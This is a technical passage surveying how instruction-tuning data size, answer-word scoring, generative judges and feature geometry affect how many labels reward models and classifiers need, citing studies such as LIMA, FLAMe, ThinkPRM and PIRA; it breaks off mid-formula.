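Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Maybe Only 0.5% Data Is Needed*, used an algorithm to choose the examples. They wanted a model for a single task, textual entailment, and tuned Galactica, which has 1.3 billion weights. Their pool came from P3, the prompt collection behind T0, and covered entailment and three other types of task. The selection works like this:

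1. Write every example as an instruction followed by its answer.
2. Run it through a pretrained language model, average the internal vectors of its tokens, and scale the result to length 1. Each example is now a point in space.
3. Group the points into clusters, find the cluster that contains the most entailment examples, and take its centre.
4. Pick the entailment example closest to that centre as the first member of the selected set.
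5. Add the entailment example that is farthest from its nearest selected neighbour. Repeat until the set is large enough.

The last step, called KCenterGreedy, spreads the selection out. Suppose five examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the algorithm starts from 1. It next adds 10, the example farthest from 1, and every example is then within a distance of 1 from a selected one. Adding the two examples closest to 1 instead would have left 9 and 10 unrepresented.

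Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on five entailment test sets. The averages were:

| Tuning data | Share of the pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.19% |
| Four types of task, ten instruction wordings | 100% | 54.06% |
| Four types of task, one wording | 10% | 52.37% |
| All entailment examples, one wording | 5% | 62.95% |
| Selected entailment examples, one wording | 0.5% | 56.64% |

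Training on 0.5% of the data gave higher accuracy than training on the full pool, 56.64% to 54.06%. The gain came from dropping tasks other than entailment, which raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Cutting the entailment examples from about 160,000 to 16,000 then lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. The result therefore concerns specialising in a task that already has plenty of labels, and it doesn't show that a small general set prepares a model for new tasks. The method also doesn't reduce the labelling needed, because it uses every example's answer to choose which examples to keep.

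It is also unclear how much the algorithm contributed. Chen and colleagues compared it with choosing the examples closest to the centre, the farthest ones, or a mix. All three did worse than no tuning, with accuracies of 31 to 32%. Several of the three models' scores on individual test sets are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that these models were giving the same answer to every question. The paper doesn't include a comparison with 16,000 random examples, which would have been a tougher test.

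### Selected sets against random ones

Later studies compared selection methods with random selection. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested popular methods across several datasets, set sizes and benchmarks, and found that they often did not consistently beat random subsets. Selection could also cost more than tuning on the full dataset. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that almost no method clearly beat random selection on two datasets of around a million examples or more, and that variety in the data mattered more than its quality. However, one method in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) beat random selection by two points on average when selecting from pools of up to 6 million examples.

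Very simple rules for choosing examples can work too. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. Models tuned on them consistently beat models tuned on LIMA's examples or on AlpaGasus, a dataset chosen using quality scores from GPT-3.5.

Moon and colleagues showed that such rankings depend on the training settings. They tuned Llama 2 on LIMA's examples and on the 1,000 longest from Alpaca, with 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. LIMA's examples looked better under some settings and Alpaca's under others. The best settings used 15 passes, while most earlier studies used three, so those studies may have been comparing undertrained models. With the best settings, the longest Alpaca examples arguably did better.

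The disagreement continued into 2026. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that sets containing 10% of the data beat the full set on nearly every evaluation. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared 10,000 random examples with full pools of 52,000 to 100,000. The random sets scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower than the full pools on one model and 0.7 to 2.7 points higher on the other. Both models were already instruct versions, so this shows that they gained little from more data of the same kind, but not how much a base model needs. Jha et al. (2023) offer better evidence on that in *LIMIT*, where they tuned MPT models with 7 and 30 billion weights on 1,000 to 60,000 examples. They found that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for good results on both standard benchmarks and open-ended answers graded by a model.

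### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set should be enough because the model has little left to learn. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews further evidence for this view, including findings that tuning mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic words.

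Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested it on tasks with right and wrong answers. They tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples from maths, coding and other tasks, and accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

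They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K word problems and the maths version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers to these problems in 84.4% of comparisons. But on questions that require combining several facts, it favoured the more accurate model. LIMA's wins with human judges may therefore partly reflect presentation, at least on problems where a wrong answer can look good.

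*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate superficial changes from deep ones, counting as superficial any gain a base model could get from changing only its final linear layer. Such changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but left a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. This is encouraging for safety work, although the paper tested how a model responds, and a classifier has to judge other people's text.

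Part of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it through the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of at least δ on a task T, given access to a model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all three can be compared in bits. Nobody can compute the minimum program size, so the measurements are upper bounds. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Reaching 78.4% took up to 151 kilobytes, and larger programs barely improved on that. Both sides can therefore be right, because decent performance takes very little new information but the last few points can take far more.

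By the same measure, the base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely changed the post-trained version's score. The post-trained model needs less new information to do the task well, which resembles needing fewer labels. However, its post-training data included GSM8K training problems, which could account for some of the effect.

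### From good chat answers to a good reward model

No published study appears to have trained reward models from checkpoints tuned on instruction sets of different sizes. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) reported a 15.5% higher score when starting from an SFT checkpoint instead of its base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that the training stage of the starting checkpoint matters, but neither paper varied the amount of instruction data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) varied the number of preference pairs instead.

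The closest experiment is by Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(good) / π_ref(good)) − log(π(bad) / π_ref(bad))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under the starting checkpoint, and β controls how close the model stays to that checkpoint. Of 10,000 examples in total, 0, 100 or 1,000 went to supervised fine-tuning and the rest to preference training. In maths, using less than 10% of the examples for supervised fine-tuning improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

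The gain from 1,000 examples may not carry over to reward models. When the researchers read a sample of answers, they found that the base model often replied with a single word or phrase, and that preference training alone did not reliably teach it the required step-by-step format. A little supervised tuning fixed this. A reward model with a scalar head doesn't write answers, so it may not benefit from learning how to format them.

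A reward model also has to prefer a correct solution to a well-presented wrong one. LIMA's examples seem poorly suited to teaching this, given the GSM8K results, and almost none of them are judgement tasks. Even the 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions come from tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing. A set of the same size with many judgement tasks might do better than LIMA, but chat evaluations would not show it.

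Another reason not to choose a starting checkpoint by its chat answers is that LIMA's answers improved during training while its predictions of held-out text got worse. Nobody has tested which of the two better predicts reward-model accuracy. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found a similar problem with reinforcement learning. Repeating fewer distinct examples raised maths scores after supervised tuning, but high scores did not reliably predict how much reinforcement learning would add.

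A direct test would be to tune copies of one base model on, say, 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 instruction examples, then train a reward model from each checkpoint on the same preference pairs. The test should also vary the number of pairs. With 50,000 pairs, the reward model might learn whatever a small instruction set had left out, and the difference between 1,000 and 100,000 instruction examples might only show up with a few hundred pairs.

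## Scoring with the model's own answer words

A new scalar head starts with random weights, so training uses the first labels to learn which direction in the model's internal vector means "good". An instruction-tuned model can already answer a question such as "Is this response helpful?", and a developer can turn the probabilities of its possible answers into a score. If those answers are better than chance, training starts from a reward model that partly works.

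### A linear head that exists before the first label

A language model's output layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. To find the probability of "yes", the model takes the vector for "yes", u_yes, and its last internal vector h, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results, and takes the exponential. It then divides by Z, the sum of these exponentials over the whole vocabulary:

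p(yes) = e^(u_yes·h) / Z  and  p(no) = e^(u_no·h) / Z

Z is the same for both words, so taking logarithms and subtracting removes it:

log p(yes) − log p(no) = (u_yes − u_no)·h

This is a scalar head, r = w·h + b, with w = u_yes − u_no and b = 0.

Suppose h has three entries, u_yes is (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and u_no is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3). The head is their difference, (0.3, 0.7, −0.2). A good response gives h = (1, 0.5, −1) and a score of 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.85. A bad one gives h = (−0.5, 0.2, 1) and a score of −0.15 + 0.14 − 0.2 = −0.21. The good response scores higher, as it should, and the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is 0.30. A new head with random weights, such as (−0.1, 0.2, 0.1), would give the good response −0.1 and the bad one 0.19. The loss would then be 0.85, and correcting the order would require training the head on labels.

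Base models have this head too, because the derivation requires only an output layer. Instruction tuning matters because it changes h. After "Is this response helpful?" a base model may be about to produce another question, in which case the gap between "yes" and "no" may have little to do with the response. Instruction-tuning data includes many short verdicts, and training on each one pushes h towards the output vector of the correct answer. In the version of the FLAN collection used by Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, 120 million of the 396 million examples have a one-token answer. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard get their scores from answer words in the same way.

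Labels can then improve the ready-made head. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, put both responses into one prompt and train the model to answer "A" or "B". If d is the output layer's score for the correct letter minus its score for the wrong one, and only these two letters count, the usual next-token loss becomes −log σ(d). That is the Bradley–Terry loss again, except that the gap comes from reading the two responses together instead of scoring each by itself. They also use label smoothing, which treats every label as having a small chance ε of being wrong:

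L = −log σ(d) + ε·d

The second term penalises large gaps. With ε = 0.1, the value they chose, the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.9, a gap of about 2.2, and training shrinks any larger gap. By itself, this penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, by only 0.7 points in the larger of their two models and 0.2 in the smaller, although it sounds useful for noisy labels.

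### How many labels an answer word saves

Le Scao and Rush measured how many training examples this method saves on eight language-understanding tasks. They compared two versions of RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights that learned to fill in blanks in text. In the first, a prompt turns each example into a sentence with a blank, and the model fills in an answer word. For example, given a passage about posthumous marriage and the question of whether it is possible to marry a dead person in France, the model fills in "yes" for true or "no" for false. The second version adds a new classification head to the same pretrained model.

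They trained both versions on amounts of data ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset, for a total of 1,892 runs. Every run lasted at least 250 steps, whereas for Gupta and colleagues smaller training sets also meant shorter training. At each size they kept the best result reached with that much data or less, using the best prompt for the task. Choosing the best prompt slightly favours the answer words, because they were tested with several prompts and the other version with only one kind of head.

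To test whether the meaning of the words matters, Le Scao and Rush also replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. A name has an output vector, but before training that vector is unrelated to the right answer. The table gives the average number of labels saved, calculated from the area between the learning curves, with the standard deviation across the 16 ways of leaving out runs.

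| Task | Answer words instead of a new head | Answer words instead of names | Names instead of a new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 |
| MultiRC (questions on a text) | 384 ± 378 | 74 ± 56 | 309 ± 320 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 288 ± 242 | | |
| RTE (entailment) | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 |
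| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 281 ± 137 | | |
| CB (entailment) | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (word senses) | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 |

Using answer words reduced the number of labels needed on seven of the eight tasks. On CB, which has only 250 examples, it saved 90 labels, 78 of which depended on the words' meaning. On RTE, names did worse than a new head, so the whole saving came from meaning. These two results fit the idea of a ready-made head. The MNLI result mostly doesn't, since nearly all of the 3,506-label saving remained when the answers were names. With more data, the model apparently learned what each name stood for and still benefited from the sentence around the blank. Le Scao and Rush did not test a new head placed after that same sentence, which would have shown whether the wording of the input was enough.

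Using the model's own answer words can also hurt if their meanings don't match the labels. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) compares meaningful answer words, the same words shuffled between the labels, and newly added words with random vectors. The meaningful words did best and the shuffled ones worst, even though training could adjust the vectors in every case. If a policy defines "harmful" differently from everyday usage, some of the training labels may be needed just to correct the meaning the model starts with.

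RoBERTa had no instruction tuning, so these savings are available to any language model with a suitable prompt. Instruction tuning should increase them by improving the model's first answers, but this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

### Answer words against a new head in larger models

A reward model with a scalar head can be more accurate than one that scores with answer letters on data like its training data, but less accurate on data from other sources. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same 400,000 preference labels, starting from instruct versions of Llama with 8 and 3 billion weights. With 8 billion, the scalar head was right on 69.3% of new pairs from the training source, against 66.8% for the answer letters. On RewardBench, which draws on other sources, the answer letters scored 80.0% against 74.1%, and on its safety part 79.6% against 74.9%. The smaller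 model showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that a scalar head overfits more easily because it only has to map each response to a number. The answer-letter model also sees both responses at once, which may help it compare them regardless of the head.

Both models in that comparison had plenty of labels. To test adaptation to a new task, the same researchers built another model, also called GRAM. They first trained Llama to write two responses to each prompt, which needs no preference labels and which they liken to instruction tuning. They then trained it on 400,000 general preference labels. After further training on 3,000 labels for summaries, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000.

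A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the first stage better. With 5,000 summary labels, a model that skipped this stage scored 56.5%, while one first trained on 100,000 general examples scored 71.6%. Removing all examples about summarising from that first stage lowered the score only to 67.4%. So training a model to write responses first can reduce the number of labels needed, even when the model starts from an instruct checkpoint, and most of the benefit doesn't depend on training on the same task.

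On multiple-choice questions, a new head can work better than the model's own answer words. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on five sets of questions about common sense and science. One version lists the options and trains the model to produce the letter of the right one. The other reads each option separately, scores it with a new scalar head, and trains the model to give the right option the highest score. The new head was 2 to 3 points more accurate in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, but there was no significant difference above 3 billion.

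Part of the reason may be that the smallest model gave up little by switching to a new head. Before fine-tuning, its answer letters were right 40.7% of the time on average, compared with 35.0% for guessing. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model already scored 68.8%, and the new head still did better there. Another possible reason is that a letter, unlike "yes" or "helpful", has no meaning of its own and must be matched to an option elsewhere in the prompt. The training sets held between 1,119 and about 40,000 examples, so the result is only weak evidence about which method would work better with 200.

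Clavié and colleagues instruction-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small fill-in-the-blank model with 395 million weights, on 20 million FLAN examples with one-token answers. They then fine-tuned it on tasks such as sorting news by topic or recognising emotions. Predicting an answer word with the model's own output layer matched or beat using a new classification head, with the largest gains where the classes were hard to tell apart. The method worked noticeably less well with older models such as RoBERTa-Large, which they attribute to less varied pretraining data.

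### Reward models that answer in words

FLAMe applies the idea at a much larger scale. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) began with PaLM-2-24B, a Google model already instruction-tuned on the Flan collection. They gathered 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research and turned them into 102 tasks, each with a written definition and instructions. In some tasks the model picks the better of two responses. In others it rates coherence on a five-point scale or decides whether an article supports everything in a summary. The target is always text, so the model needs no new output head.

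They made FLAMe-RM by training for 30,000 steps on this mixture, then for 50 more on four sets of preference pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-24B, instruction-tuned | 89.9% | 61.2% | 55.3% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
| FLAMe, after 30,000 steps | 94.7% | 66.2% | 88.5% | 94.7% | 86.0% |
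| FLAMe-RM, after 50 more | 92.2% | 75.7% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 87.8% |

The first row shows how well a general instruction-tuned model from 2024 judged responses using its answer words alone. It picked the better chat response nine times out of ten, but on safety it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and on reasoning it scored below that. The head start therefore depends heavily on what the model is asked to judge. Newer models start from a much higher level, but a developer should still check the untrained model on the policy in question before counting on a head start.

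At eight examples per step, the last 50 steps used only 400 examples. This result is less remarkable than it would be with new data, because all four datasets were already in the FLAMe mixture. The extra stage therefore shifted the model's emphasis towards skills it had already practised, mostly on hard chat, and accuracy on easy chat and reasoning fell slightly.

A third version started again from PaLM-2-24B with a better-balanced mixture and reached 87.0% after 5,000 steps, using about 25 times fewer examples than FLAMe. To find the balance, Vu and colleagues trained briefly on each task and measured the change in RewardBench scores, because the benchmark has no separate development set. Someone with a new policy would need extra labelled examples for this step. Every version started from an instruction-tuned model, so the paper's results don't isolate the contribution of the Flan stage.

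*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) introduces TinyRM, a set of ModernBERT models with 150 and 400 million weights, trained to complete a prompt modelled on FLAN. The prompt states the criterion, gives two responses as choices 0 and 1, and ends with a sentence that has a blank for the better choice. Separate 400-million-weight models for chat, reasoning and safety averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, compared with 91.0% for a Llama 3 reward model with 70 billion weights. On reasoning, TinyRM scored slightly higher than the Llama 3 model, at 91.2% against 90.6%.

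Pan first tried a new classification head on the same models and reports that the fill-in prompt did much better, but gives no figures for the difference. Pan acknowledges that the comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is uneven, because TinyRM is given both responses together while the official test scores them separately. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three areas scored only 75.6%.

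These models had FLAN-style prompts but no general instruction-tuning stage. Chat was the specialists' weakest area, at 78.8%, and one pass of supervised fine-tuning on a set of conversations raised it to 83.9%. This is only one result, but it suggests that ordinary supervised tuning helps even when the prompt already has the right format.

### An instruction in front of a new head

PIRA comes close to the test that Le Scao and Rush left out, with a written instruction in the input and a new, random scalar head at the output. Xue (2025), in *PIRA*, argues that an ordinary reward model sees only a question and an answer, so it has to learn from the labels both that its task is scoring and how to score. PIRA puts an instruction first, for example to judge how useful the response would be to a general user. Training draws a random instruction for each example. At test time, the final reward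 is the average over K instructions:

R(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ r(x, y | t_k)

where x is the question, y the response and t_k the k-th instruction. PIRA also averages over several runs of the head with some of its inputs randomly switched off, which adds only about 7% to the running time.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, adding the instruction raised accuracy on a cleaned set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from 64.3% to 73.0%. Using both kinds of averaging added another 2.5 points. On a second dataset of Reddit preferences, the instruction added 2 points. A prompt can therefore keep much of its benefit with a random head, at least on some data, so using the model's own answer words can't be the only reason that prompts reduce the number of labels needed.

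PIRA's advantage was largest between 100 and 1,000 labels. With 500 labels from the original helpfulness and harmlessness data, PIRA scored 9 points higher than a reward model without instructions, and beyond 10,000 labels the two scored similarly. But Xue trained for two passes in batches of 32, or only about 31 updates for 500 labels, with a very low learning rate for everything except the head. Such training hardly changes the internal vectors, so a good prompt matters more than it might after longer training. Part of the 9-point gain may come from comparing PIRA with a baseline that had not finished learning.

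One of the four models, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model, and its average accuracy across six datasets rose from 65.7% to 70.1%. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit without instruction tuning by writing a better input.

### Writing out a judgement before scoring

A generative reward model produces its verdict as text, and many recent ones write an explanation first. If s is the prompt, z the explanation and l the verdict, training on examples with explanations minimises

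L = −log p(z | s) − log p(l | s, z)

The second term is the answer-word loss with the explanation added to the input. The first term gives the model hundreds or thousands of tokens to learn from per example, whereas a scalar head gets one comparison.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested how far this reduces the number of labels. Their model, ThinkPRM, checks a mathematical solution step by step. They made the training data as follows:

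1. Take solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have marked each step as right or wrong.
2. Have QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, write out a check of every step.
3. Keep a check only if all of its verdicts match the human labels and it isn't too long.
4. Stop at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels.

For comparison, the ThinkPRM paper also trained a classification head on the same 14-billion-weight starting model, using sets of 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 98,000 solutions, the largest of which has 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM, trained on 500 or 1,000 checks, improved far faster with data. With 8,000 labels, it was better at finding mistakes in solutions than the head trained on all 712,000. It also beat that head by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming tasks when used to choose between candidate answers, although it had been trained only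 on mathematics.

The number of labels understates how much help ThinkPRM had. A model more than twice its size wrote the explanations, so ThinkPRM learned from that model's reasoning as well as from the human labels. The starting model was also a reasoning model that could already check mathematics to some extent. Before training, many of its checks ran on without reaching a verdict or ended in the wrong format, and fine-tuning largely fixed this. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, gained more than 70 points of F1, and it is hard to see how 1,000 examples could have taught it enough new mathematics to explain that gain. As with LIMA, a small training set seems to have brought out an ability the model already had. A model may not have an equivalent ability to apply a new safety policy.

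*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for preferences. With 1,000 labels on science and engineering questions, its model was 17.1 points more accurate than a generative reward model trained on the same labels directly from an instruct checkpoint. Before that, the GRAM-R² model had trained on a million labelled pairs and then on more pairs that it labelled itself. The 1,000 labels also came from the dataset used to train the model that wrote its explanations. Both models started with instruction tuning, so the gap measures the effect of GRAM-R²'s long additional training in judging.

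### Wording, ties and the cost of reasoning

Scores taken from answer words can change with the phrasing of the question and with how the text is split into tokens. Khalifa and colleagues saw F1 move by up to 3 or 4 points when they changed a few words in the instruction to an untrained judge. Sood and Savelka cite work in which accuracy shifted by up to 11% depending on whether the space before the answer letter was a separate token.

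Training on labels reduces the problem. After fine-tuning RoBERTa, Le Scao and Rush found that differences between prompts were mostly smaller than differences between repeated runs, although one prompt was clearly better on BoolQ when there were few labels. Averaging over several instructions also helps. In Xue's experiments, going from one instruction to six cut the standard deviation from 1.8 to 1.2 and raised accuracy from 73.2% to 74.4%, but it requires running the model six times. The order of two responses in a prompt can also affect the verdict, so GRAM scores each pair in both orders and averages the results.

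A model that rates responses from 1 to 5 will give many of them a 4, and a reward model that can't distinguish between those responses is of little use for training. The probabilities the model assigns to the digits contain more information than the digit it outputs. Suppose one response gets probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the ratings 3, 4 and 5, and another gets 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The model rates both responses 4, but the averages weighted by probability are 4.2 and 3.8.

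Scoring with the probability of an answer word works less well when the model writes an explanation first. Once the text has concluded that response A is better, the probability of "A" is close to 1 whether A is much better or only slightly better. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model compare responses with one another instead of using these probabilities. A response's reward is the number of others it beats, so four responses with a clear order get 3, 2, 1 and 0. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method repeats the comparisons and drops the least consistent result.

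Chatbots trained with these rewards scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 35.8% for those trained with rewards based on probabilities. But the method needs many comparisons. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and each comparison may involve a long explanation. Wang and colleagues reduce the number by comparing every response with a few fixed reference responses, so two references would need only 32 comparisons. However, a plain count of wins against two references can take only three values, which would bring back the ties.

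Cost is the hardest of these objections to answer, because developers pay for labels once but for reasoning every time they use the model. ThinkPRM's checks usually take 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while a scalar head needs a single pass over the response. For a reward model that scores a few thousand solutions, generating these checks may cost less than collecting hundreds of thousands of labels. A safety classifier that screens every message on a large service has a much tighter budget, but it can use only the answer word, or write an explanation only for difficult cases. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's advantage over the classification head came mainly from harder problems, which supports using the extra computation there if a cheaper model can tell which cases are hard.

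## Why better internal features need fewer comparisons

Instruction tuning could reduce the number of labels needed even if the model's answer words are not used. It changes the whole network, including the last internal vector h, and may make good and bad responses easier to tell apart from h. A new scalar head would then have less to learn.

### Reward-model training as logistic regression

Suppose a developer freezes the language model and trains only the scalar head. Each response then has a fixed vector h, and the gap between the two scores of a pair is

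r_good − r_bad = w·(h_good − h_bad)

With x = h_good − h_bad, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

L = −log σ(w·x)

This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with x as its input and no constant term. In the earlier example with three-entry vectors, x = (1.5, 0.3, −2), and the head w = (0.3, 0.7, −0.2) gives a gap of w·x = 1.06.

Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights has a single best solution. If training runs long enough, the head's random starting weights don't affect the result, which depends only on the labels and the vectors.

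These vectors vary in how much information they carry about quality. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, fitted such a regression to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for every token. After training on 32,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the regression picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of new pairs, compared with 51.8% for always choosing the longer reply. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9%, so the linear regression missed some of the information, but the signal was faint even with the network.

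Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, got more encouraging results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with only 1,000 preference pairs. They compared training a small network on top of the frozen model with fine-tuning the full model. Each reward model chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt, and a stronger reward model scored the choices. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the frozen version averaged 1.43 and the fully fine-tuned version 1.49. On summaries, the frozen version scored higher, 0.78 to 0.69. Updating the features helped little with so few pairs, which suggests that the instruct model's features already contained much of what could be learned from the labels. They did not run the same comparison on a base model.

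### What each direction costs in labels

Ordinary linear regression gives a rough guide to how many labels a head needs. It predicts a number instead of a choice, and each label contains random noise with variance σ². The excess error is how much larger the squared error of the fitted rule is than that of the best possible linear rule. In the simplest setting, which Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, takes as a starting point, it is about

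excess error ≈ σ²k/n

where k is the number of directions in which the rule can vary and n is the number of labels. Each direction needs its own weight, and estimating each weight from noisy labels adds about σ²/n to the error.

Suppose quality depends on 50 directions in a base model's vectors. With 500 labels, the excess error is (50/500)σ², or 0.1σ². If instruction tuning gathers the same information into five directions, 50 labels give the same excess error.

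The guide underestimates the error when there are barely more labels than directions. Mourtada proved that if a method has to work for every linear rule, its average excess error can't be lower than σ²k/(n − k + 1), however the inputs are distributed. With 60 labels and 50 directions, this bound is 4.5σ², while the simple guide gives 0.83σ². With 60 labels and five directions, the bound falls to 0.09σ². Reducing the number of directions can therefore make a set of labels large enough when it would otherwise be far too small.

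This is only an illustration. Real reward models use a logistic loss, and their training usually changes the features as well as the head. A preference label also carries at most one bit of information, less than a number does. But for frozen features, the best achievable error in learning from comparisons also grows in proportion to the number of directions divided by the number of labels, according to earlier results summarised in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025).

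### When only a few features matter

The worked example assumed that the developer knows which five directions matter. In practice, h has thousands of entries and the labels also have to reveal which ones to use. Yao and colleagues worked out the cost of this search when only k of the d weights in the head differ from zero. The best achievable error is then proportional to

(k/n) × log(d/k)

instead of d/n. For a vector of 2,048 entries, k × log(d/k) is about 186 when k is 50 and about 30 when k is 5. Ignoring constant factors, reducing k from 50 to 5 now cuts the labels needed by a factor of six, not ten. Both numbers are far below 2,048, so the search costs much less than estimating every weight.

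Trying every possible set of k weights would take too long, so Yao and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, β times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. On a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%. The head used about 4.5% of its weights (92) with 800 preference pairs and about 7.5% with 3,200 pairs. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the penalty raised accuracy by only 0.9%.

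Yao and colleagues made the penalty weaker as the number of pairs grew, which lets more weights stay nonzero, so the 92 weights don't measure k. Part of the 3% may also come from having any penalty at all, because the comparison head had none and fit 2,048 weights to as few as 800 pairs. Llama-3.2-1B is a base model, so a head can work with few features even without instruction tuning. This experiment doesn't test whether tuning reduces the number further.

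### How practice on other tasks could reduce the number of directions

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, proved that practice on other tasks can have this effect under certain conditions. In the simplest version of their model, inputs have d entries, but all tasks depend on the same k combinations of them. A learner first finds these combinations from N examples of practice tasks, then fits k weights to n labels for the new task. Leaving out constants and noise, the error is proportional to

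dk/N + k/n

compared with d/n without practice. Take d = 2,000, k = 50, a million practice examples and 500 labels. The error with practice is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and without it 4. Only the second term depends on the scarce labels, because the practice examples pay for finding the shared features.

The proof requires practice tasks varied enough to use all k combinations, and practice inputs that vary in every direction that the new task's inputs do. If no practice task depends on a distinction that the new policy draws, practice doesn't train the learner to keep it. Unlike this model, real instruction tuning starts from a network that already has useful features and uses one output layer for every task.

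Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the internal representations of pretrained and instruction-tuned models on more than 60 tasks. The pretrained models already encoded some tasks well, and instruction tuning greatly improved how others were encoded. Instruction tuning should therefore save more labels for some judgements than for others, and it could save almost none where the base model's vectors are already good.

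Further post-training doesn't always make response quality easier to read from a model's internal features. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models further with six preference methods, then fitted logistic regressions to the difference vectors. KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad, made preferences easier to separate. DPO made them harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, although it slightly raised Llama's score on a chat benchmark, from 6.33 to 6.45. So a model can improve as a chatbot while its features become less useful to a linear head. ORPO also made preferences harder to separate in these two models, but it cut Llama's chat score to 2.12, so that result may simply reflect a damaged model.

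### Fine-tuning with 200 numbers

Most developers don't freeze the model. They train hundreds of millions or billions of weights on a few thousand labels, and a naive count of directions would suggest that this can't work. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers fine-tuning really has to set. They wrote the model's weights as

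θ = θ_0 + P(z)

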